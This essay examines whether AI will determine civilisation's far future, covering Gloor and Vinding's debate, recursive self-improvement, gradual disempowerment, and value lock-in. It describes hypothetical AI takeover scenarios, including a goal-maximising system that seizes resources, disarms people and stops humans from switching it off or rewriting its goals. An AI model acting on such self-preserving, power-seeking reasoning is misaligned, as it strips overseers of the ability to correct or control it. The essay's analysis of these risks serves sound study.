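# Whether AI will determine the long-run future, and what that means for other causes

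## What the claim says and what it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning and research. Some philosophers and researchers claim that AI will determine the very long-run future of civilisation. More precisely, they claim that unless a catastrophe comes first, AI systems will eventually control whatever intelligence from Earth does with the part of the universe it can reach. Altruists divide their money and effort among cause areas, which are broad problems such as malaria, farmed animals or nuclear war. People who accept the claim often conclude that work in most cause areas matters for the long run mainly through its effect on AI.

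The conclusion is only about the long run. A bed net that keeps a child from catching malaria does good this year, whatever happens in a million years. The argument favors other work over bed nets only if one accepts some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral reason to choose one action over another now.

Writers on the subject usually mean AI that is much more than a useful tool. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the thinking and deciding that shapes the world, regardless of who directs them.

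### Where the idea came from

The core of the claim is at least as old as Turing's (1951) *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing pointed to the same thought in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

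Good, a statistician from Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion. He thought human survival depended on building the first such machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The problem of control has since grown into a research field called alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers or users intend.

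Neither of them said much about how long machine control would last. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2005), offers a concept for that question. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that it might then be stable forever. His main evidence was the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies, which would reach a singleton if it went one step further. That is weak support for a forecast about all future time, and he named cryptography as a technology that could work against the trend.

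Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience. In a review, Brundage (2015) describes its central idea as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. The book compares humans alongside such a system to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

In the same year, the essayist Tomasik stated the claim plainly in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, writing that "the long-term future of our galaxy will be dictated by AI". He saw biotechnology and nanotechnology as lower-level systems that AI would direct. He also drew on ecology, where two species that compete for the same role do not share it indefinitely, and inferred that either humans or machines must end up as the most intelligent beings on the planet. The analogy is loose, because species do not build one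 another, and the most intelligent party need not be the one in control. Tomasik also wrote that AI need not be the main focus of attention, because some other technology or social force might come first and deserve priority. Lukas Gloor later developed the claim into a fuller argument about priorities, which is discussed in the next section with the evidence on AI progress.

### The size of the stakes

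Tomasik wrote about the galaxy, but known physics allows for a much larger reach. The future light cone is the region of space and time that anything starting from Earth now could still affect. Nothing travels faster than light, so light sent today marks its edge. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that because the expansion of space is speeding up, this light will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. They make up less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe in principle today.

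Spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies than light could. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how many galaxies a civilisation could reach with probes that land, copy themselves from local material and build whatever comes next. The number depends heavily on launch speed.

| Speed at launch | Furthest reach, in light years | Galaxies within reach | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
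| 50% of light speed | about 4 billion | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 80% of light speed | about 7.6 billion | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 99% of light speed | about 13 billion | 4.1 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Light itself | 16.5 billion | about 20 billion | Ord |

The count falls steeply at lower speeds because volume grows with the cube of distance, and because a coasting craft loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. Speed explains only part of the jump from 4 billion to 20 billion, because Ord also used a later, higher estimate of the number of galaxies in a given volume.

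Armstrong and Sandberg put the weight of the self-copying part at 30 grams, including the AI that runs it, and drew the launch energy from a swarm of solar collectors built from the planet Mercury. On those assumptions, the launches would use at most six hours of the swarm's output. With a 500-tonne payload, they would use up to 11,400 years of output, which is still short on a cosmic scale. Nobody can build any of this now. The calculation also assumes that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and that they can automate any task they can perform, so it gives an idea of what physics permits but is little evidence of what anyone will do.

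Speed of departure matters very little. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only one part in 5 billion of the total. Improving the quality of what a civilisation does in each galaxy by the same fraction would make up for the lost year. This is a large part of why longtermists care more about which values and institutions spread from Earth than about how soon they set out. Ord warns that these limits on which galaxies can be reached may not hold if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating.

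We also can't tell from a count of stars whether filling them would be good. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, for example through simulated minds and wild animals on new planets. This estimate is his personal judgement, and it covers only suffering, not happiness. He advised working to make a spacefaring future more humane if it comes, and leaving it to others to ensure that it comes. Someone who expects such a future to be happy will put more weight on survival than Tomasik does, but both have reason to care how the AI transition goes.

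### Three readings of "determined by AI"

People who agree that AI will determine the future may mean quite different things by it.

The most demanding version, "rule by AI", is that AI systems will rule by goals of their own. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The machine has a reason to take resources that people depend on, because it can use them for more computing power. It can also foresee that people would object, which gives it a reason to disarm them. This would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain decisive power over humanity. Anyone who defends this version has to show that AI becomes powerful enough, that it comes to act on goals its makers did not intend or can no longer revise, and that nobody stops it. If the version is right,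 it is fairly clear what to work on, namely alignment and keeping unaligned systems away from power.

Under "rule through AI", people keep power and AI greatly increases it. Tomasik considers one country with a monopoly on superintelligence. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union, so a monopoly need not end in conquest. But AI would allow far closer surveillance and control than any government had in the 1940s, and the country might simply outcompete everyone else economically. Rule through AI is easier to defend than rule by AI because it could happen even if alignment succeeds and the machines do exactly what their owners want. For the same reason, it gives less guidance about what to work on. The future would depend on that country's laws, on whether anyone could remove its leaders, and on its moral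 circle, the set of beings whose interests a person, a society or an AI system counts. Better alignment techniques might even strengthen a bad government's control.

The least demanding version is that the AI transition is the period whose outcome lasts, whoever rules at the end of it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine the ancient Greeks going through the transition and giving the machines their own values as a final goal. Most people today would regard the result as a tragedy, since the Greeks accepted slavery. It would make little difference to the slaves whether a machine, a tyrant or the Athenian assembly governed afterwards. Anyone who expects lasting rule by AI or through AI already accepts this version, so it is at least as probable as either. It also covers arrangements that fit neither, such as a treaty among many states whose terms the transition fixed. But it gives very little guidance,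 because the person in Athens who did most for the long run might have been someone who argued against slavery and never worked on the machines.

Someone can therefore persuade readers of the version about timing and then give advice that only the version about rule by AI supports. For example, the claim that the AI transition will have lasting results is not enough to show that altruists should move into technical AI research.

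### The argument in six premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. No catastrophe from another source stops the development of AI first.
2. AI becomes capable enough to hold most of the power in the world, for itself or for the people who direct it.
3. The outcome of the AI transition lasts for an extremely long time.
4. That outcome could go more than one way.
5. People today can shift it in a direction they can predict.
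6. Effects on the far future count heavily in deciding what to do now.

The conclusion is that work on other causes matters for the long run mainly by affecting whether an AI transition happens or how it goes.

The catastrophes in premise 1 include any existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The words "from another source" are needed because an AI takeover could itself be an existential catastrophe. Lesser disasters also count if they stop the technology from being developed. Tomasik put the odds of human-level AI within some 300 years at about 75 per cent, assuming no sustained collapse of the world economy, no global nuclear war and no large war fought with nanotechnology. The section on nuclear war and engineered pandemics covers this premise, and the next section covers premise 2.

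Premise 3 is the claim that there will be lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as the values that govern it, will very probably hold for an extremely long time. Without lock-in, AI would be one more powerful technology whose effects later generations could undo. Bostrom says only that stability might result from better surveillance and control. The section on whether an outcome set by AI would last examines how much more anyone can say.

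Premises 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. A slight push changes where a roulette ball lands, as premise 4 requires, but nobody can tell beforehand where the push will send it, as premise 5 requires. Premise 4 depends on path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend lastingly on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The Singularity Institute, an early AI risk research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that trying to intervene would make no sense if the outcome were predetermined. Premise 5 also requires foresight and effects that don't wash out. An action's effects wash out when they fade until the future is much as it would have been without it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom offer some hope, arguing that people will build their own successors and so may be able to influence those successors' goals. That makes influence possible in principle, and the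 section on whether people today can predictably change the outcome covers how far it reaches in practice.

Premise 6 is moral, so no forecast can settle it. The sections on particular causes therefore discuss separately the good that each cause does for beings alive now.

The argument needs all of its premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If, for illustration, each of the first five has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. A longtermist can fairly reply that one chance in three is plenty when billions of galaxies are at stake, but this supports taking AI very seriously, which is a weaker conclusion than the one about other causes.

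The conclusion also requires that other work has no lasting effects that bypass AI, an assumption that is not among the six premises. Premises 2 and 3 make such effects less likely, because whoever holds most of the power for an extremely long time could reverse most of what came before, but they may leave much of it in place.

Tomasik stresses that the development of AI is part of a larger social history. It depends on how governments fund research, on whether the industries behind it remain stable, and on the ideas people use to make sense of it. So even if the whole argument is sound and other causes matter mainly through their effect on AI, a cause that strongly affects any of these could have great long-run value.

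## Whether AI will hold most of the power

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, updated 2019), Lukas Gloor argued at length for premise 2, that AI will come to hold most of the power in the world, whoever directs it. He concluded that people who care about the far future should concentrate on futures that AI shapes. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, published the paper.

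He uses "AI" broadly, for any future in which "some outgrowth of information technology", perhaps together with biotechnology, has replaced biological human minds as the dominant force. The replacement could be a single superintelligent computer, several interacting systems, or a society of human minds copied onto computers. The main dispute about his essay is whether his arguments support a claim that broad.

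### Gloor's route to "the ultimate lever"

Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the most intelligent agents are, almost by definition, the most likely to shape the future. He gives the example that people completely dominate other animals when their interests conflict.

He next argues that machines can match people. He cites a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. If nobody finds a good enough design, engineers might still copy a human brain by scanning it in fine detail and running its pattern of computation on a computer. They could then duplicate the copy a hundred times, speed it up and set it to work on AI research.

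Gloor also sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and bigger heads had drawbacks, such as more deaths in childbirth, that don't constrain engineers. Signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in brains, a computer can fill a warehouse, and anyone can copy and edit software. Natural selection did not maximise speed either, and rockets already fly about 150 times as fast as a peregrine falcon.

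Once AI systems help with AI research, progress may speed up, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Gloor thinks nobody can rule out a jump from below human level to far above it in less than a year. But he calls the idea speculative and also finds a transition over years or decades plausible.

Gloor argues that greater intelligence does not change a system's goals, so an AI whose only goal is to minimise spam would get better at that without coming to care about people. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, he adds that almost any final goal gives a system the same intermediate goals. Like the machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the spam filter has a reason to take more resources, eventually including those in space. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, because either would leave more spam in the world. Gloor also expects AI systems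 to be maximisers, which never treat a goal as finished. A system that was 99.99 per cent sure of success might use a galaxy's computing power to become 99.991 per cent sure.

Gloor therefore calls AI "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. He compares it with the US Constitution, which still matters after more than two centuries. A superintelligence would guard its goals more carefully than any institution does (the next section examines that claim) and would use far more matter and energy. In a world without one, people's achievements would fade as their societies changed.

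### Cognitive ability and power

Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) replies to Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph. Vinding shares Gloor's aim of reducing suffering but thinks Gloor uses "intelligence" in two senses. Gloor defines it as the ability to achieve goals, but his evidence, such as chess programs and the genius of the mathematician John von Neumann, is about cognitive ability.

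Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People would be better at improving these machines, but most machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the physical maximum, so their efficiency can double only a couple of times. Building more machines takes ore, transport and energy, all of which grow slowly. Computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly level or even fell a little. People took over the planet with a combination of brains, hands, speech, upright walking and a growing stock of tools. Big brains alone were not enough, since long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do but no technology.

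The distinction is sound, and it breaks the link between Gloor's definition and his evidence. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because power is relative. Limits on engines and power stations apply to everybody, so they don't protect the weaker side in a conflict, and a group can gain power by directing existing machines better than its rivals do. Vinding answers that modern infrastructure depends on the cooperation of millions of people, and he does not see how anyone could seize it without destroying its productivity. This is a good objection to a sudden seizure, but it does not apply if the owners willingly hand over control because AI runs things better.

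Vinding also argues from chess that people may already be close to the ceiling at many tasks. On the Elo scale, which measures players' relative strength, a beginner has about 800 points, Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. So the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player near the ceiling can still lose almost every game. Under the Elo formula, a player who is D points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Carlsen, 718 points behind the machine, could expect to score fewer than 2 points in 100 games.

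### One machine against the rest of civilisation

Vinding's second complaint is that Gloor switches between a wide claim and a narrow one. The wide claim, which Vinding accepts as very plausible, is that beings we would recognise as biological humans will not control most of the future. The narrow claim is that a single system will take over the world and then pursue a goal it was given at the start. Gloor's talk of getting the goal right on the first attempt, and much of what he writes about intermediate goals, makes sense only for the narrow claim.

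Vinding thinks the narrow claim extremely unlikely. A system that could overpower everyone would have to be far ahead of every rival team's system and of the rest of the economy, which he finds about as credible as a Bugatti appearing in the Stone Age. He argues that people would have tested many slightly weaker versions beforehand and could build specialised software to fight a rogue machine. He also doubts that engineers could easily make such a wide range of abilities serve one supreme goal, since humans have competing drives and a complex machine might too.

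The argument from competition is a strong objection to the scenario of a single rogue AI. But in Vinding's account, AI systems also provide much of the defence. If people are safe only while their own AI systems keep defeating hostile ones, a lot already depends on what AI systems do, which makes the wide claim more likely.

He makes a similar point about space. People with advanced tools could settle it about as fast as a rogue AI could, since both would approach the same physical limits, and all the suffering that Gloor fears from AI could also happen under human direction. Vinding considers human-driven settlement much more likely, so he asks why altruists should give priority to settlement by a rogue AI. This weakens the idea that the stakes are high only if AI goes rogue. However, the two scenarios overlap. The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe carry an AI to run them, because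 no crew could, so people who settled space that way would be ruling through AI. The outcome would depend heavily on their values and on whether their machines carried those values out.

### Eight probabilities multiplied

To show how far apart the two of them are, Vinding treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplies the probabilities.

| Probabilities | Eight steps | Product |
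|---|---|---|
| Gloor's, as Vinding imagines them | eight numbers from 0.93 to 0.99 | about 0.77 |
| Vinding's own | eight numbers from 0.01 to 0.4 | about 0.00000004 |
| Roughly in between | 0.5⁸ | about 0.004 |
| Closer to Gloor's | 0.75⁸ | about 0.1 |

He says the individual numbers are more or less random and illustrative, although their range roughly reflects where he thinks the two of them stand. He does not say which step each number belongs to. He argues that even someone who leans towards Gloor ends up with about a one in ten chance, which he thinks is too low for Gloor's scenarios to dominate all others.

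The products depend a lot on how the argument is split into steps. Splitting each of the eight steps in two and keeping a probability of 0.5 for every piece would lower the in-between figure from 0.004 to 0.000015, without any new information about AI.

Correlation between the steps matters more. Vinding correctly writes the calculation as a chain of conditional probabilities, in which each number should already take the earlier steps as given, but people find that hard to do. Someone who doubts all eight steps for the same reason, say because they doubt that machines will ever be broadly capable, should drop most of that doubt once the first few steps are taken as given. As another example, a reader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Gloor's whole row is right and a 90 per cent chance that Vinding's is would get a probability of about 0.08, roughly twenty times the in-between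 figure.

A chain also gives the probability of only one route to a result. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a world that AI controls, the chance that at least one did so would be 27 per cent. Vinding's low product is therefore evidence against a single system seizing power and keeping its original goal, but it is hardly any evidence against the wide claim, which he himself accepts as very plausible.

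A one-in-ten chance would also justify a great deal of work if nothing else had comparable stakes. Vinding's case for spreading effort more widely therefore depends less on the multiplication than on his view that human-driven settlement has equal stakes and is more likely.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A takeover by a single AI system becomes much more plausible if AI can speed up its own development so fast that one system gets far ahead of the others. Vinding argued in 2018 that people had long used their best computers to design the next ones, without runaway growth. By 2026, measurements showed AI systems doing a good part of AI research themselves.

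Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such a feedback loop would speed up by itself. The authors are nine economists. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. Working against this, new ideas may get harder to find. Progress accelerates without extra researchers or extra computing power if

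return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The authors set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

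Their rough estimate is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

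The conclusion is sensitive to rough inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of the estimates they list has it, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent with the other inputs unchanged, and their own 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. But if total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. There is some evidence of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the authors, in a note for the research organisation METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

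Company figures show how quickly AI use has grown, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster research goes. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool, though lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. On choices about how to proceed with AI research, a Claude model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025. At OpenAI, spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A company seems unlikely to pay that much for no benefit, but the chart does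 not measure the benefit.

Vinding's warning about physical limits still applies. Some algorithmic improvements help only with more computing power, and experiments need computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Vinding gave little weight to software as a limit on progress, and by 2026 better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

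The same paper draws a distinction similar to Vinding's. "Narrow" capability helps AI improve algorithms, and "broad" capability helps it do useful work in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier work. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Even that could open large gaps in power between companies or countries, which makes people ruling through AI a more immediate worry than a single AI taking over.

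A forecaster who expects no acceleration can still accept premise 2, because the premise has no deadline. Steady progress driven by more researchers and computing power would lead to the same outcome later.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could come to hold most of the power without sudden progress or any machine that plans to seize it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work, and the authors think this less visible reason may matter more. A state, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even an autocrat has to keep the public reasonably cooperative.

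With AI, firms and governments could stop needing people. A firm that has humans oversee every decision will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. About 60 per cent of national income in the United States goes to workers. If machines do the work, workers lose this income and have less to spend, which reduces their influence over what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might try to protect their place in the economy by law, but companies that gain from replacing them can spend some of the gains on influencing laws and public opinion.

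In the milder of two outcomes the authors describe, people stay comfortable through investments or government payments while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. The authors compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Rising wages would not prove that people are safe, because in a simple model the authors present, wages grow at first as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything.

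Most of Vinding's objections don't apply to this route, because it doesn't require a machine to defeat the rest of civilisation or serve one supreme goal, and limits on energy and hardware would slow it but not reverse it. But it does require AI to become the better or cheaper choice in nearly every role, which Vinding doubts. He expects people to move into jobs that machines cannot do, including some where customers want a human. Such jobs could protect incomes, but machines could still make the large decisions if people worked mainly as companions and carers.

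A harder problem for the argument is that people own the machines, at least for now, so when wages fall as a share of income, the money goes first to those owners. That could leave a small human elite with enormous power, again ruling through AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise them closely. That is a forecast, and how well owners can supervise will depend partly on the monitoring tools they develop. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still essential in many jobs, their loss of influence would probably stop too.

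### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything without governing anyone. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They are describing current AI, predicting its foreseeable future and recommending how to treat it.

The prediction depends on how long inventions take to spread. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan separates a new method, such as a language model, from a product built on it, such as a code editor, and from the later stages in which people adopt the product and adapt to it. He stresses the large gap between models and products, since a good test result does not show that a product is useful. Data from firms support him so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite,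 nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of power is close to Vinding's. According to a summary of their essay, they think human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence, and that people can control AI in many ways, such as auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, written by a critic, reports that they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

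The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that control would be enough without alignment. The spending at OpenAI fits fast adoption and the survey of executives fits slow adoption, but the two findings are compatible because AI researchers are about the easiest users to win over. Neither finding shows how fast a much more capable system would spread.

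Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. On their site, AI as Normal Technology, they told readers who had moved towards their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not have understood it. They also remarked that opposing worldviews can each seem self-evidently true to the people who hold them. Their consistency is to their credit, but it also makes the thesis hard to test with short-run evidence. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

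Their prediction covers only the foreseeable future, whereas premise 2 is about what happens eventually. A delay of several decades, though it would matter greatly to anyone choosing a career now, would hardly affect a claim about the next million years. So only their view that people will stay in control, however widely AI spreads, bears on the premise.

Even Narayanan's own account leaves it unclear how much control this would be. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post about an interview with him, he described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI systems. They would keep the legal right to overrule the systems, but if the systems' decisions were usually better, executives who often overruled them would lose ground to competitors who did not. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive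 pressure, which could be just as strong if AI spread slowly.

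## Whether an outcome set by AI would last

Premise 3 says that the outcome of the AI transition will last for an extremely long time. Kings and dictators have controlled nearly everything in their countries, but their successors undid much of what they had done, so holding most of the power is not enough to make an outcome last. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain what AI would change.

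### Why earlier regimes and values did not last

Foreign conquest has ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use these examples in *AGI and Lock-in*, which argues that AI could remove the main causes of such instability. They add that outsiders can unsettle a regime without invading. Japan, for example, almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

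Leaders also die, and their successors may want something different. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where the regime tried to stay the same but each new leader differed in personality, health and competence. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They could both be right if most dictators fall for reasons other than old age, but the leader's death is the main remaining danger for the few regimes that are secure against everything else.

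Values can change even if nobody invades and the government survives. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

People also overthrow their own governments. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021) that this happens when people with enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop them from discussing it by controlling schools and news media, hiding spies among the population, and watching its own officials even more closely. A government staffed by loyal machines would have far fewer officials who might rebel.

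In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists two more causes of change. Rulers have never been able to see or control most of what goes on in their countries, and elected governments usually want to improve society rather than keep it as it is. He expects technology to weaken every cause of change except competition between societies, because governments with very advanced technology could still attack one another.

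### The claim and its conditions

In the 2023 version of their paper, released by the research organisation Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and their claim does not require superintelligence.

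They attach several conditions. People would have to invest heavily in making AI systems stable, and the necessary methods might come some time after AGI. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution would also have to aim to stay in charge.

By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run future is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. This covers tyrannies, but also a thoughtful society that stays open to new arguments but is very unlikely to meet one that changes its mind. According to Formation Research, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in more narrowly, as a singleton run by AGI whose values do not change.

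Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) reviewed the arguments for and against lock-in being technically possible and identified the questions this depends on. Karnofsky relied on the notes for his claim that digital technology could make societies extremely stable. Parts of *AGI and Lock-in* also grew out of an unfinished report by Riedel, so the notes, the paper and Karnofsky's essay are closer to one line of argument than to three independent ones.

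### Storing values without errors

An institution that wants to keep its values first needs a detailed record of them. Writing is a poor record, because authors leave out most of what they think. Nobody can find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a technology invented last year. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that have spent a long time asking the institution's founders how they would handle difficult cases. Later generations could then start up the stored mind and ask it about new cases.

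Stored data decays as stray particles and faulty hardware flip bits from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden worked through the example of keeping a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day, based on a figure for ordinary computer memory, and that the system repairs all the copies once a day.

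| Copies of each bit | What it takes to lose the bit | Result for the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one flip | only 0.4% of bits have never flipped |
| 3 | two flips on the same day | about 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | three flips on the same day | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

With five copies, there are ten ways to pick the three that flip, so the chance of losing a given bit on a given day is about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying this by the number of bits and by the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that at least one bit is lost.

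A fire or earthquake would destroy all the copies in one building, so Finnveden also imagined five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost on any day and engineers replace it within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site will be working at all times. Storing the petabyte this way takes 25 petabytes in all. The same method protects calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer.

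The example is only an illustration, and it assumes that a civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware and that failures are independent. But a single event, such as a flaw in the repair software, could corrupt most of the copies at once. If the chance of such an event were one in a trillion each day, the chance of at least one in a billion years would be about 31 per cent, and adding more copies that run the same software would not reduce it.

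### Exact copies and changed meanings

The interpretation of data can change even if the data is stored perfectly. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools.

AI systems could also come to interpret their instructions differently. A system has to learn about the world to act in it, and that learning could change its values if they are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as they seem to be in people. New situations can also make an old instruction unclear. A system instructed to protect democracy would have to decide whether a digital person who makes a thousand copies of herself gets one vote or a thousand, a question the people who wrote the instruction may never have considered.

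Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction gives no protection here, but propose other safeguards. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. Because the choice of facts could affect the answer, the institution could brief many copies differently and have them compare their views. It could also have less informed copies question better informed ones, and treat it as a warning if the questioners think the others have broken a rule that the questioners never wanted broken.

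These methods work best against random drift. Copies of one mind share its blind spots, so a misleading argument that persuades one of them may well persuade most of the others, in which case a majority vote will not help. This is the same weakness as the shared flaw in the repair software. One suggestion is that the institution avoid such arguments altogether, by stopping philosophical research or even halting technological progress so that hardly any new situations arise.

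That would make stability much easier to achieve, but an institution that stops all progress too early might never manage to leave Earth. The authors also think that all institutions that reflect seriously on ethics might end up with similar values, in which case only those that refused to reflect could lock in something different.

### Checking successors

Over millions of years, the institution would have to replace its AI systems many times, and each new system would need to share the old one's aims. Human organisations face a similar problem when they hire, but Finnveden and colleagues think it would be easier to solve with AI. The institution could simulate a candidate system in thousands of situations, including emergencies in which disloyalty would benefit it. It could also inspect the candidate's internal computations and return it to an earlier state if anything looked wrong.

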